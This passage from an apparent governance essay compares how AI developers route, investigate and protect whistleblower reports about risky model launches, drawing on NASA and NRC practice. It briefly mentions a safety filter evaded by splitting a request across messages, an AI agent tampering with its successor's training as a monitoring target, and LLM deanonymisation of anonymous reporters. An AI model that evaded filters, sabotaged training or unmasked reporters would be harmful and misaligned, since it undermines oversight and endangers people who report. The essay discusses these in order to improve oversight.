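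| How it ends | Correction if substantiated; possible public notice of a material risk | Outcome shared within privacy and legal limits | Notice that the review has ended |

AIWI had criticised OpenAI's three-page policy of 2024 and given the company 13 recommendations, five of which it rated critical. In a preliminary assessment of the 13-page replacement, AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly met eight of the recommendations, including three of the critical ones. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the feedback arrived, so these figures do not measure AIWI's influence on the changes.

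AIWI counted three critical improvements in OpenAI's new policy: Compliance has a central role, where the old process relied heavily on the Legal team; AI safety concerns have their own category; and there are deadlines for communicating with people who report concerns. This count overstates how much the policy helps in launch disputes, because OpenAI put the deadlines in its misconduct procedure, which doesn't cover a tester who reports a weak filter.

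AIWI also noted that OpenAI still described no separate process for reports about senior leaders and published nothing about how it monitors the channel. Reporters who disagreed with an outcome had no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. The lack of an appeal is a particular problem before a launch. If Compliance wrongly concludes that SAG had the full test results, the tester may be the only person who knows about the mistake. The tester's only defined options are to report again or to go to a government authority, which the policy allows without notifying OpenAI.

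### The Mythos Preview allegation

Anthropic's noncompliance line depends on somebody being able to say what the RSP requires, which can be difficult even for a simple publishing duty. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to make generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Selected partners used it for defensive cybersecurity instead. On the same day Anthropic published an analysis of the risk that the model might sabotage the organisations using it. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argued that this analysis was probably late.

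Under version 3.0 of the RSP, when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

The critic thought the case on public deployment was stronger. Anthropic's launch partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. In the system card, the document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic cited the duty to publish a discussion and called the model significantly more capable than its predecessor. That suggests Anthropic regarded the April release, which extended access to more than 40 further organisations, as a public deployment.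 The critic saw no principled reason why those organisations' access should count as public deployment when the launch partners' earlier access had not.

One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use a model, and the public could not use this one. Anthropic might have copied the passage from an earlier system card, or drafted it while still planning a general release. Another reader had lost patience with this kind of defence and thought that a company that doesn't want to be held to its commitments should stop writing ambiguous ones. The critic accepted that the first reply was reasonable but pointed out that, on that reading, a model available to outside companies but not to the public would fall under neither duty, even though Anthropic no longer controls everything that happens to it.

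The 30-day duty is harder to assess. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. If it had determined that day that the model posed significant additional risks, the discussion would have been due around 25 March. By the critic's calculation, publishing on 7 April was on time only if Anthropic made the determination after 8 March or never made it. The RSP set no deadline for this determination. Anthropic described the sabotage risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was significant. The critic consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which responded that there was a strong case for a violation, but the critic found this part of the allegation "iffy".

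The first allegation is plausible but unproven, because it depends on what Anthropic meant by two undefined words. An Anthropic employee could have made the same argument through the noncompliance line, because the argument concerns a duty in the RSP. The report would have gone by default to the RSO, who also decides how to interpret the policy. The employee could instead have chosen another executive to receive it, or argued that it concerned the RSO's conduct and should go to a director.

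At OpenAI, a similar complaint about a missing document under the Preparedness Framework would normally count as an AI safety concern. Compliance would then ask whether the decision makers had enough information. This process is poorly suited to complaints about publishing rules, because the decision makers might have been well informed even if nothing was published.

Asking informally, before the partners received the model, whether early access counted as public deployment would have taken less effort than any of this. Anthropic could then have written down an answer or published the analysis sooner. It has since revised the wording of both duties. In version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, which makes the test clearer. But it still doesn't define "publicly deploy", and the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its determination.

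The alleged violation was also less serious than it sounds. If the critic was right, Anthropic only needed to publish a document to fix it, and had done so by 7 April. The critic doubted that the details mattered much for extinction risk, except as evidence of whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist. An employee who thought the partners shouldn't have had the model at all would have had a different objection, and the duty to publish would have helped only by delaying the partners' access.

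### When a rule becomes a judgement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, still committed the company to holding back models without adequate safeguards. For an employee who thought the safeguards fell short, the noncompliance line would have been the right place to object. The employee might well have lost the argument, since Anthropic would have had to judge what risk was acceptable.

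Anthropic has since replaced that commitment with its own weighing of risks and benefits, alongside public goals for improving its safeguards. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, noted that Anthropic calls the goals "no hard commitments" but accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Missing a goal is therefore not a breach, although hiding the miss would be. An employee could still report, for example, that:

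- Anthropic has let more than six months pass without publishing a Risk Report;
- a Risk Report leaves out something it must contain, such as a discussion of how well the safeguards work;
- the CEO and RSO relied heavily on the risks from competitors' models without getting approval from the Board and the LTBT;
- Anthropic has changed a safeguard described in a Risk Report and has neither recorded nor reported the change;
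- Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, but is going ahead without a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

Only two of these could easily hold up a launch. The Board and the LTBT can withhold their approval, and Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead. That promise applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which will be rare in a close race. Anthropic could fix most of the other breaches by publishing something.

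Some breaches are also hard for staff to spot. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, which are fair reasons, but fewer people can now compare what it tells the public with what it knows.

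A gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards shows how much the rule on changed safeguards can achieve. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been missing for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. An employee who noticed earlier would have had something concrete to report, because anyone with access could check whether the filters were on. But the RSP lets Anthropic either keep its practices in line with its description or report the deviation later, generally in the next Risk Report. The disclosure may therefore have satisfied the rule, however long the filters had been off.

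Anthropic had good reasons to want fewer fixed rules. It found that the old three-month deadline for evaluations had pushed teams to test often but less thoroughly. It also argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections moved ahead, the world could end up less safe. A policy full of rigid rules would also produce many noncompliance reports that were correct but unimportant. But as fixed rules are replaced, a noncompliance line covers less and less of what staff are likely to worry about, unless the company also widens the line's scope.

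Anthropic could adopt OpenAI's question, so that staff could report that the people approving a launch lacked important information without having to identify a broken rule. OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's duties to document every report and its findings and to update the Board each quarter. The tester with the cyberattack filter could then raise the concern, and the company would have to record what it did about it. Neither company's published process does both, and a combined process would still need a deadline short enough for the response to affect the launch.

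### What other developers publish

Most other developers publish much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found a full public whistleblowing policy only at OpenAI (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Alphabet's code of conduct covered staff at its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Meta mentioned a whistleblower policy in its code, offered an integrity line and published its full harassment policy. xAI had answered the institute's survey questions about its whistleblowing system. The institute rated the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having no transparency.

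In survey answers collected by November in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to its public code and said it had several internal policies covering whistleblowing. Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and did so in December. In its November review of published policies, the institute found no public whistleblower policy at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics directed employees to a Compliance Officer and promised them protection from retaliation.

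AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as holdouts in late January 2026, and in December it had named the French developer Mistral as well. Microsoft is not among AIWI's holdouts or in the institute's July table, so these comparisons don't show what it offers staff who object to a model release.

AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. Secrecy alone doesn't show this, since a large company may have a well-run system and see no reason to advertise it. But outsiders, including prospective employees, can't check. The published fragments are also a poor guide to how companies handle launch disputes. Alphabet's code of conduct has to cover advertising staff and accountants as well as model testers, and a tester at Google DeepMind can't learn from a promise to investigate violations what happens to an objection when nobody has violated anything.

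Publishing a policy is also a smaller commitment than accepting a legal duty, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. When Anthropic revised its noncompliance policy in February 2026, staff received the new version about a month before the public did. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

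## Choosing who receives a report and who investigates it

When a tester files a report about a model's cyberattack filter, the person who receives it decides what kind of problem it is and who will investigate. That person could call the CEO the same afternoon or leave the report in a queue. Choosing the recipient is the most important decision in designing a channel, because deadlines and anonymity achieve little if the report goes to someone who can't understand it or has a reason to drop it.

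A good recipient would meet four criteria, but none of the usual candidates meets them all. The recipient would understand the finding well enough to see why six failures in ten is alarming. Their bonus and standing wouldn't depend on launching on time. They could delay the launch themselves. They would also have obligations to the reporter, such as confidentiality and an answer.

| Recipient | Technical understanding | Freedom from launch targets | Power to delay a launch | Duty to the reporter |
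|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | High | Low | Low | Little beyond passing the concern on |
| Safety officer | High | Low if the officer also approves launches | High | Whatever the policy promises |
| Compliance | Low without expert help | Fairly high | Can only escalate | Whatever the policy promises |
| Legal department | Low | Moderate | Informal, but executives seldom ignore legal advice | None, since the company is the client |
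| Board committee | Usually low | Fairly high | High if the board grants it | None unless the policy creates one |
| Outside ombudsperson | Varies | High if the contract is secure | None | Confidentiality, under the terms of appointment |

A board committee can have formal power over releases. OpenAI's can delay one, and GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. But directors meet only occasionally and depend on management for most of what they know, and they would need someone to explain the tester's raw results to them.

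An outside ombudsperson is independent of management, hears concerns in confidence and helps resolve them. This suits a tester who is afraid to approach anyone inside, but the ombudsperson can only try to persuade the developer to act. Outsiders may also lack the evidence to assess a concern. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. Such an expert could say whether a 60% failure rate would normally be worrying, but not whether this test was sound.

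The strongest objection is to having the legal department receive reports. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports. Company lawyers are "not obligated to report those complaints to the government" and must serve the company rather than the whistleblower. AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. A tester who later sued for retaliation might never see those discussions.

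Company lawyers do serve the company, as the objection says, but so do compliance officers and directors. American professional rules make the company the client, not its executives, and can require a lawyer who knows of a serious legal violation to take it to the board. Company lawyers can therefore help oppose an illegal launch, but they are poor recipients for reports about a launch that is lawful but reckless, because they can truthfully advise that the company may go ahead. Testers who want a lawyer to represent them have to find one outside the company, which AIWI recommends doing before escalating any high-stakes concern.

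### The officer who also approves the launch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer handles noncompliance reports by default and approves launches with the CEO. The officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it and oversees the resources for carrying it out. Jared Kaplan, who held the role in December 2025, was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

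There are good reasons to give one person all these jobs. An RSO who has spent weeks on a model's risk assessment already knows what the filter does, which other safeguards back it up and whom to ask about it. Skipping the briefings could save several of the nine days left. The RSO can also withhold approval, whereas a compliance officer who confirmed the failure would still have to persuade someone to hold the launch. If reports went elsewhere, the RSO might approve launches knowing less about what staff had found.

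These advantages are greatest before the RSO has approved anything. Afterwards, upholding the report means finding that their own approval broke the policy. Even an honest officer would struggle with this, having already judged much of the same evidence good enough.

The power to interpret the policy adds to the problem. In its first-year review, Anthropic also found that it had replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy without updating the policy. It said the old wording was ambiguous about whether this required an update, judged the new tests to be better, and clarified the next version. Anthropic may well have been right about the tests, but an officer who approves launches, interprets the rules and helps rewrite them can resolve a complaint without deciding whether anyone broke a rule.

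*Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* described a new reporting process in which the RSO was the only named recipient, and a reader asked about reporting to governments. Staff can now choose another executive instead, but that executive probably reports to the CEO, who approved the same launch. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the RSP's main procedures about once a year, which is too late to help a tester who has nine days.

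A Board member must be available to receive reports about "the conduct of the RSO". Anthropic could read this phrase narrowly, as covering only personal misconduct, or broadly, as covering any launch the RSO approved. It could remove much of the conflict of interest by adding a sentence adopting the broad reading.

Anthropic could also keep most of the benefits of involving the RSO by dividing the work. The RSO would hear about every concern that didn't involve personal misconduct, explain the background and hold the launch if worried. Someone else would decide whether Anthropic had broken the policy and when to close the report.

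### Compliance and its borrowed experts

OpenAI's Compliance team is less involved in the launch, since its published role doesn't include approving models. But it can't judge a cyberattack filter without help, and the people who know most about the filter nine days before launch are those who built it, tested it or rated its failures.

Suppose Compliance questions the engineer who gave the finding a middling rating. The engineer sincerely explains that the team knew about the problem and that other filters catch most of these requests. The compliance officer can't tell whether this is a good answer, so he or she repeats the judgement that the tester wanted someone to check.

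OpenAI confirms there are no conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but its policy describes no similar check on the experts who review safety concerns. AIWI found it unclear whether those experts come from inside or outside the company.

The people who worked on the launch may be the only ones who know how the other filters work, so Compliance should ask them for the facts, then ask someone from another model's team what those facts imply. Compliance should also send SAG the tester's raw results along with any expert's summary, and let the tester respond before closing the review. Finding an uninvolved expert will be harder if OpenAI's risk specialists now work inside product teams, as TNW reported.

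### Who hires, pays, appraises and dismisses

A recipient can sit in a separate department and still depend on the people who want to launch. To find out how independent a recipient is, a director or a prospective employee could ask:

- Who appointed this person, and did anyone responsible for launches have to agree?
- Whose budget pays for the person's salary, staff and test runs?
- Who writes the appraisal and sets the bonus, and do revenue or release dates affect either?
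- Who can dismiss or reassign the person, and whose consent do they need?

If the CEO appoints, pays and can dismiss the person who receives reports, that person isn't independent of launch decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes enough to show whether this is the case. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Officer "a designated member of staff" without saying who designates or can dismiss that person. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found it unclear how independent OpenAI's Compliance team is from Legal, HR and executives. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy names Compliance as the "impartial function" that European law requires, but doesn't say who controls the team's pay.

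Anthropic sets a demanding standard of independence for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice of reviewer. An employee who owns company shares could never meet this standard, so it would be unrealistic to apply it to an internal recipient of reports. But a board committee could appoint the recipient, set their budget and pay, and be the only body able to dismiss them.

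A long fixed term would help too. The director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board's official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia examined at length how a safety organisation can look independent without being so.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff in the relevant meetings were largely silent.

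After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to address this problem by creating a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but its head never received that authority. In 1990, congressional auditors warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from "activities whose safety-related performance they were responsible for overseeing", but NASA didn't centralise the funding. By the time of Columbia, the official who carried out a pre-launch safety review for headquarters also advised the shuttle programme on safety. The Board described him as "expected to render an independent assessment of his own activities". The RSO is in a similar position when a report challenges a launch the RSO approved.

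The Board recommended a separate engineering authority, funded directly from headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, reporting on the inquiry, quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the new authority could excuse a programme from a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that the shuttle was ready to launch.

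The Board took its model partly from the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

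NASA later created a system it calls technical authority. The head of the agency delegates this authority to engineers, safety specialists and medical officers whose funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee. They can use a formal dissent procedure to take a disagreement up their own chain of command. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which draws on specialists from across the country to run independent tests and reviews. A similar group at an AI developer could be small. Three or four evaluators with their own computing budget could rerun the filter test without the launch team's help, and Compliance could consult them.

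Separate funding hasn't protected NASA from pressure, though. In June 2024, well over a decade after NASA introduced technical authority, Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered several thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. Aerospace America reported that a NASA-appointed team later found the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* described safety engineers being berated and a climate in which "dissenting views were ignored". NASA eventually chose the cautious option and brought the capsule home empty, but only after the astronauts had flown to the station in it.

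Investigators outside the programme also have less information about it. The Columbia inquiry described safety staff arguing in meetings where the other side nearly always had more data and better analysis. Independent evaluators at an AI developer would have the same problem unless they could see the launch team's test records.

Giving an independent recipient too much power also causes problems. In 2002 a task force advising NASA proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for any launch. At an AI developer, a recipient with such a key would soon be approving every release and would then have their own approvals to defend. The recipient should instead be able to delay a release for a few days while someone checks the report, but not to approve or refuse the release.

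### A routing rule

A developer can route reports by listing everyone who made, rated or approved the reported decision, then excluding them and anyone whose job depends on them. Of the people who remain, the one who best understands the subject should receive the report. If that person can't hold the launch, they should tell someone who can, and do so the same day. The excluded people can still give evidence and fix the problem, but they can't close the report.

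Because the CEO approves launches, this rule excludes every ordinary employee from handling a report about an approved launch. Only a board committee, or a recipient it appoints and protects, can handle one.

If a test result is missing from a draft Risk Report, the rule excludes only the report's drafters, and the RSO is the best recipient because the RSO can have the result restored the same day. Once the CEO and RSO have approved the report, the complaint should go to the board-appointed recipient, who can compare the test records with the full version. The public version isn't enough, since Anthropic may have redacted the result for safety reasons. If the full version omits it too, the recipient should tell the Board and the LTBT, which may already be relying on the faulty report.

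A disputed severity rating needs a second technical opinion more than an investigation, because it may not involve any wrongdoing. An evaluator from outside the launch team should rate the raw results without seeing the original rating. If the two ratings differ, the people who decide on the launch should receive both, with the reasons for each. Staff could overload the evaluators by contesting every rating, so the developer might offer a second rating only when a higher one could change the launch decision.

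A report that accuses the safety officer of misconduct, such as telling a tester to delete a failed result, should go straight to a director who isn't an executive. Anthropic's rule doesn't guarantee this, since the Board member who receives the report could be the CEO, who approved launches with the accused officer. The board committee should hire an outside investigator who reports only to the committee, and someone else should take over the officer's part in the pending launch. If the investigator confirms the allegation, the committee should reopen the earlier reports that the officer closed.

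## Anonymous reporting and how anonymity fails

Even a well-chosen recipient can't help if the tester is too afraid of retaliation to report. The usual answer is anonymous reporting, which SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees. Companies often buy a reporting system from an outside provider, whose software keeps the reporter's name and internet address from the employer. But if only a few people could have written the report, the employer may still be able to work out who did.

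### Filing a report through a hotline

An Anthropic employee described the company's anonymous reporting line in a public forum discussion, when an earlier executive was the Responsible Scaling Officer. The employee knew the line existed but had forgotten the name of the internal shortcut to it, so they searched for it and then added aliases to make it easier to find. The shortcut opened the policy, which linked to an outside reporting platform. That link works without access to Anthropic's systems, so staff can use a private device and can still report after they leave the company. The reporter describes the concern, can upload documents, and receives a random password for logging in again. The employee added that in practice they would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed right.

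NAVEX, the provider that Anthropic used, explains to its clients' staff in its *Frequently Asked Questions* how anonymous reporters and their employer's investigators communicate. The reporter receives a report key, which works as a case number, and chooses a password. Investigators can then post questions on the site, and the reporter logs in to answer them. A company's first reply is often a generic assurance that someone is looking into the matter, according to JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns*.

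Nobody can email an anonymous reporter. University staff interviewed in Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) said people expect a direct notification, but the team can only post notes on the site and hope the reporter returns. Anyone who loses the key or password has to file a new report, according to another edition of NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*. With nine days left, the tester should log in every day, because leaving a question unread until the weekend could use up half the remaining time.

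The client company sees the report's text, its attachments and any later messages. NAVEX shows these only to staff the client has chosen and tries to keep reports from the people accused in them. NAVEX does not log IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and has promised by contract not to try to identify reporters.

These promises cover only NAVEX's own records. Its FAQ addresses whether an employer's log of websites visited from a work computer could expose the reporter. NAVEX answers that it keeps no such log itself, which doesn't rule out exposure through the employer's log, and suggests using a computer somewhere else. The tester should take that advice and also avoid uploading a file exported from a work account, because the file may contain the name of the person who exported it.

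### Three suspects out of 300

Suppose the tester does all this correctly. The filter's test result is on an internal page that 300 employees can open. Only 12 of them know enough about such filters to see why the result is alarming, and three of those 12 have already objected to the launch in meetings. The anonymous report explains the problem expertly and argues for a delay.

A manager can work out who probably wrote an anonymous report without an IP address. Suppose 300 people could have written it, which gives each a 0.3% chance of being the author. If the report's explanation shows expertise that only 12 of them have, the field narrows to those 12. Suppose three of the 12 have already objected openly, and the manager thinks each of them is ten times as likely to be the author as each of the other nine. Each objector then has a chance of about 26%, and the three together account for 77%.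 That wouldn't prove anything in court, but it is easily enough for the manager to leave someone out of the next project.

The manager may also guess wrong. People use anonymous lines partly because they don't want to object in meetings, so one of the nine could have written the report while an objector takes the blame. A ban on retaliation should therefore protect anyone a manager suspects of reporting, whether or not they did. The Anthropic employee acknowledged that when only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond making strong commitments against retaliation.

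### Style, timing and access logs

Writing style can help a manager choose among the remaining suspects. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper described giving 125 words of her unpublished writing to Claude Opus 4.7. The model named her as the most likely author, and did so again on a friend's computer. Piper is a journalist with a lot of published work, but Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, reported a similar result in *Claude knows who you are*.

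An employer has better material than the public internet for identifying an anonymous reporter by writing style, because its chat and email archives may hold thousands of messages from each suspect. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) lists text on employers' computers among the writing that can expose an unsigned author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an AI agent listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the agent used web searches and its own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when it had a database of writing samples.

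Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, so newer models would probably do better at identifying authors. An employer would also start with 12 suspects instead of thousands. But a hotline report may be much shorter than a news article and full of technical terms that all 12 use.

The tester can ask an AI model to rewrite the report. Zhang and Zhang's agent reduced the risk of identification by finding the writing habits that gave an author away and rewriting the text without them. *I Am No One* (2026) uses similar software, which profiles an author's style from a few samples and then neutralises it. But the company's internal chatbot may keep a record of the draft, and pasting the draft into a public chatbot could breach confidentiality. Phoning the hotline is simpler, because the interviewer types up the answers, which removes at least the caller's punctuation and layout. With any of these methods,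 the facts in the report still point to the same 12 people.

Timing can also help identify the reporter. A report that arrives an hour after a launch meeting points to the people who lost the argument there. Fewer than 12% of NAVEX reports come in during business hours, so one filed late in the evening wouldn't stand out. Waiting two days would make the link to the meeting less obvious, but the tester has only nine days. Replies can identify the tester too, for instance if they stop during the week one of the three suspects is on holiday.

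Companies may also record who opens which file. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relied on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's security team uses such records to trace leaks. The team gives a news article about the company to a custom version of ChatGPT, which searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information and shows who had access to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The same kind of search would work on a hotline report, although it would break OpenAI's ban on identifying people who make reports.

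### When the developer logs everything

Anthropic plans more extensive monitoring as part of its safeguards for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. Version 3.4 of the RSP describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development work and use AI systems to analyse the logs for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", including people and AI models.

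There are good reasons for this logging. A spy copying a model would leave traces in the logs, as would an AI agent tampering with the training of its successor. The logs could even help the tester by showing that nobody on the advisory group had opened the raw results.

But a tester who opens a test result late in the evening, copies the figures and then visits an outside website looks a lot like a thief. The monitoring system could flag the tester by name before anyone had decided to look for the reporter. A ban on trying to identify reporters wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would have tried. The RSP doesn't explain how Anthropic will keep this monitoring from exposing anonymous reporters.

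A developer can reduce the conflict with a few rules:

- Leave visits to the reporting site out of web logs and AI analysis.
- Before anyone searches for who opened a file mentioned in a report, require consent from the board-appointed recipient of reports.
- Record every such search, so that the recipient can check for others.
- If a security alert turns out to involve a report, send it to that recipient and keep it from the reporter's managers.

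Security staff would still need to act quickly on a real theft, so they may have to search first and explain afterwards. In that case, the staff who search should have had no part in the launch.

### Keeping secrets out of the report

Developers might ban sensitive technical details from hotline reports because a working method for beating a cyberattack filter is dangerous in itself, and the reports are stored on another company's server. But under a strict ban, a tester who wanted to write "the filter fails six times out of ten when the user spreads the request over several messages" might instead write "a safeguard is weaker than it looks". The recipient can't check that claim and, because the report is anonymous, can't rely on the tester's reputation instead. A tester who ignored the ban would give the company a separate reason to discipline them, and it might be hard to tell that discipline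 from retaliation for the report.

The tester can instead give the recipient the name of the test, its date and the location of the results, so that the recipient can look them up inside the company. This is also safer for the tester, because 300 people could have pointed to the results page but only 12 could have explained it. If the recipient needs an explanation, an expert from outside the launch team can supply it.

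The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes safety concerns directly from workers at nuclear plants. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* says that staff make other arrangements if a worker raises a security concern somewhere unsuitable for sensitive information. For some security concerns, the NRC discusses specifics only after verifying, with the worker's permission, that the worker has a job with normal access to such information, so anonymity can limit what a reporter learns in return.

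### Reporting under a name

The NRC does the same type of review for anonymous and named reports, but it prefers to have a name so that it can ask questions and share its findings. At an AI developer, an investigator who knew the tester's name could ask for a demonstration of the filter failure that afternoon, while three rounds of questions through the hotline might take three days. A name also helps the recipient judge the source, since someone who ran the test and someone who only heard about it might write similar reports.

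Anonymity can weaken a reporter's legal position too. If the company fires the tester, it can answer a retaliation claim by saying it never knew who wrote the report. The NRC (2023) normally doesn't investigate a retaliation complaint if the worker insists on confidentiality, because it can't pursue the complaint without disclosing who made it. An anonymous reporter should at least keep the report key, which could later help prove authorship.

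A tester with nine days left should usually report under their own name if someone trustworthy has the power to act. An anonymous line is most useful for people who would otherwise say nothing.

Developers can make anonymous reports safer by increasing the number of people who could have written them. Letting 600 people instead of 300 see a page of test results does little if the same 12 understand it. A short explanation beside each result, giving the pass mark and the consequences of failure, might raise the number who understand it to 50. Wider access also makes leaks more likely, so developers should be more willing to share test scores than working attack methods.

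The experts can also report as a group. If eight of the 12 sign one report, managers have less reason to single anyone out, and the recipient learns that the concern is widely shared. But somebody has to organise the report. Any colleague they approach might tell a manager, and work systems may log their messages.

An intermediary who knows the reporter's name but withholds it from the company offers many of the benefits of a named report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often asks a plant's operator to evaluate a worker's technical concern, but it first removes names and other identifying details and tries to tell the worker, so that they can object. An ombudsperson at an AI developer could confirm that the reporter saw the test, and could pass questions to them within the hour.

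The intermediary can also withhold revealing details at first. They might start by asking for the raw test results for every safeguard in the launch, so that the filter's failure comes up in what looks like a routine check. If nobody acts on the failure within a day or two, the intermediary can pass on the specifics with the tester's consent. This works best if the developer already requests raw results before every launch.

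### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has used a neutral intermediary for fifty years. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control, and their airliner crashed into a mountain. Connell (2017) recounts in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the near miss but had no system for telling other airlines about it.

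The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but decided that it would receive more reports if another agency handled them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, mostly with FAA money. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else files a report with a strip giving their name and contact details.
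2. NASA screens the report. It sends accounts of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. It passes on other urgent hazards promptly after removing the names.
3. NASA can contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.

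NASA publishes many of the resulting reports in an open database. Its analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from continuing to work for the FAA or an airline.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except when they involve crimes or accidents. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. According to the FAA, NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality as of 2021.

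ASRS has collected over 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, about 107,000 of them forwarded by airlines from their own systems. Even this neutral channel therefore depends heavily on airlines' internal systems.

From 2007 to 2016, NASA issued 2,100 safety alerts based on the reports and received 887 responses. By Connell's figures, about a third of the responses described completed or ongoing action prompted by the alert. In another 21%, respondents disputed the facts, and in 13% they said the alert contained too little information to act on.

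AI developers could fund a similar body, staffed by former evaluators with no current ties to the companies. It would be most useful for weaknesses that several developers share. If spreading a request over several messages gets past one company's filter, it may get past others, and a warning to all of them wouldn't reveal which company the report came from. A similar penalty waiver could encourage staff to report their own honest mistakes, such as forgetting a required test.

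Aviation's size is harder to copy. Connell estimated that about 1.14 million people could report to ASRS, so a near-miss report may be hard to trace once NASA removes the names, and it still makes sense without them. If an intermediary removed the company, the model and the test from the tester's report, nobody could use what was left to stop the launch. NASA also can't ground an aircraft, and Connell explicitly distinguished ASRS from a whistleblowing system.

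## Putting dissent on record before a launch

An anonymous report may never reach the executives who approve the launch, even if it reaches an honest investigator. Documented dissent puts the objection in the file those executives use to make their decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA both have formal procedures for recording and answering objections, and the NRC has also surveyed the staff who used its procedures.

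### Refusing to sign a draft at the NRC

Before the NRC issues a document, such as a safety evaluation, the staff who wrote or reviewed the draft normally sign to show that they agree with it. Someone who disagrees can refuse to sign and file a "non-concurrence". The NRC (2020) sets out the steps in its directive on the process:

1. The objector talks to their supervisor. If that doesn't settle the matter, they announce that they will object, and normally file a form within five business days.
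2. The form gives the reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and any alternatives. The objector can tick a box to request a written evaluation.
3. A programme manager checks that the objector is eligible and may arrange a meeting with the decision maker to settle the matter quickly. If the manager rejects the form, the objector gets the reasons in writing and can appeal.
4. The objector's supervisor adds comments and can join the objection.
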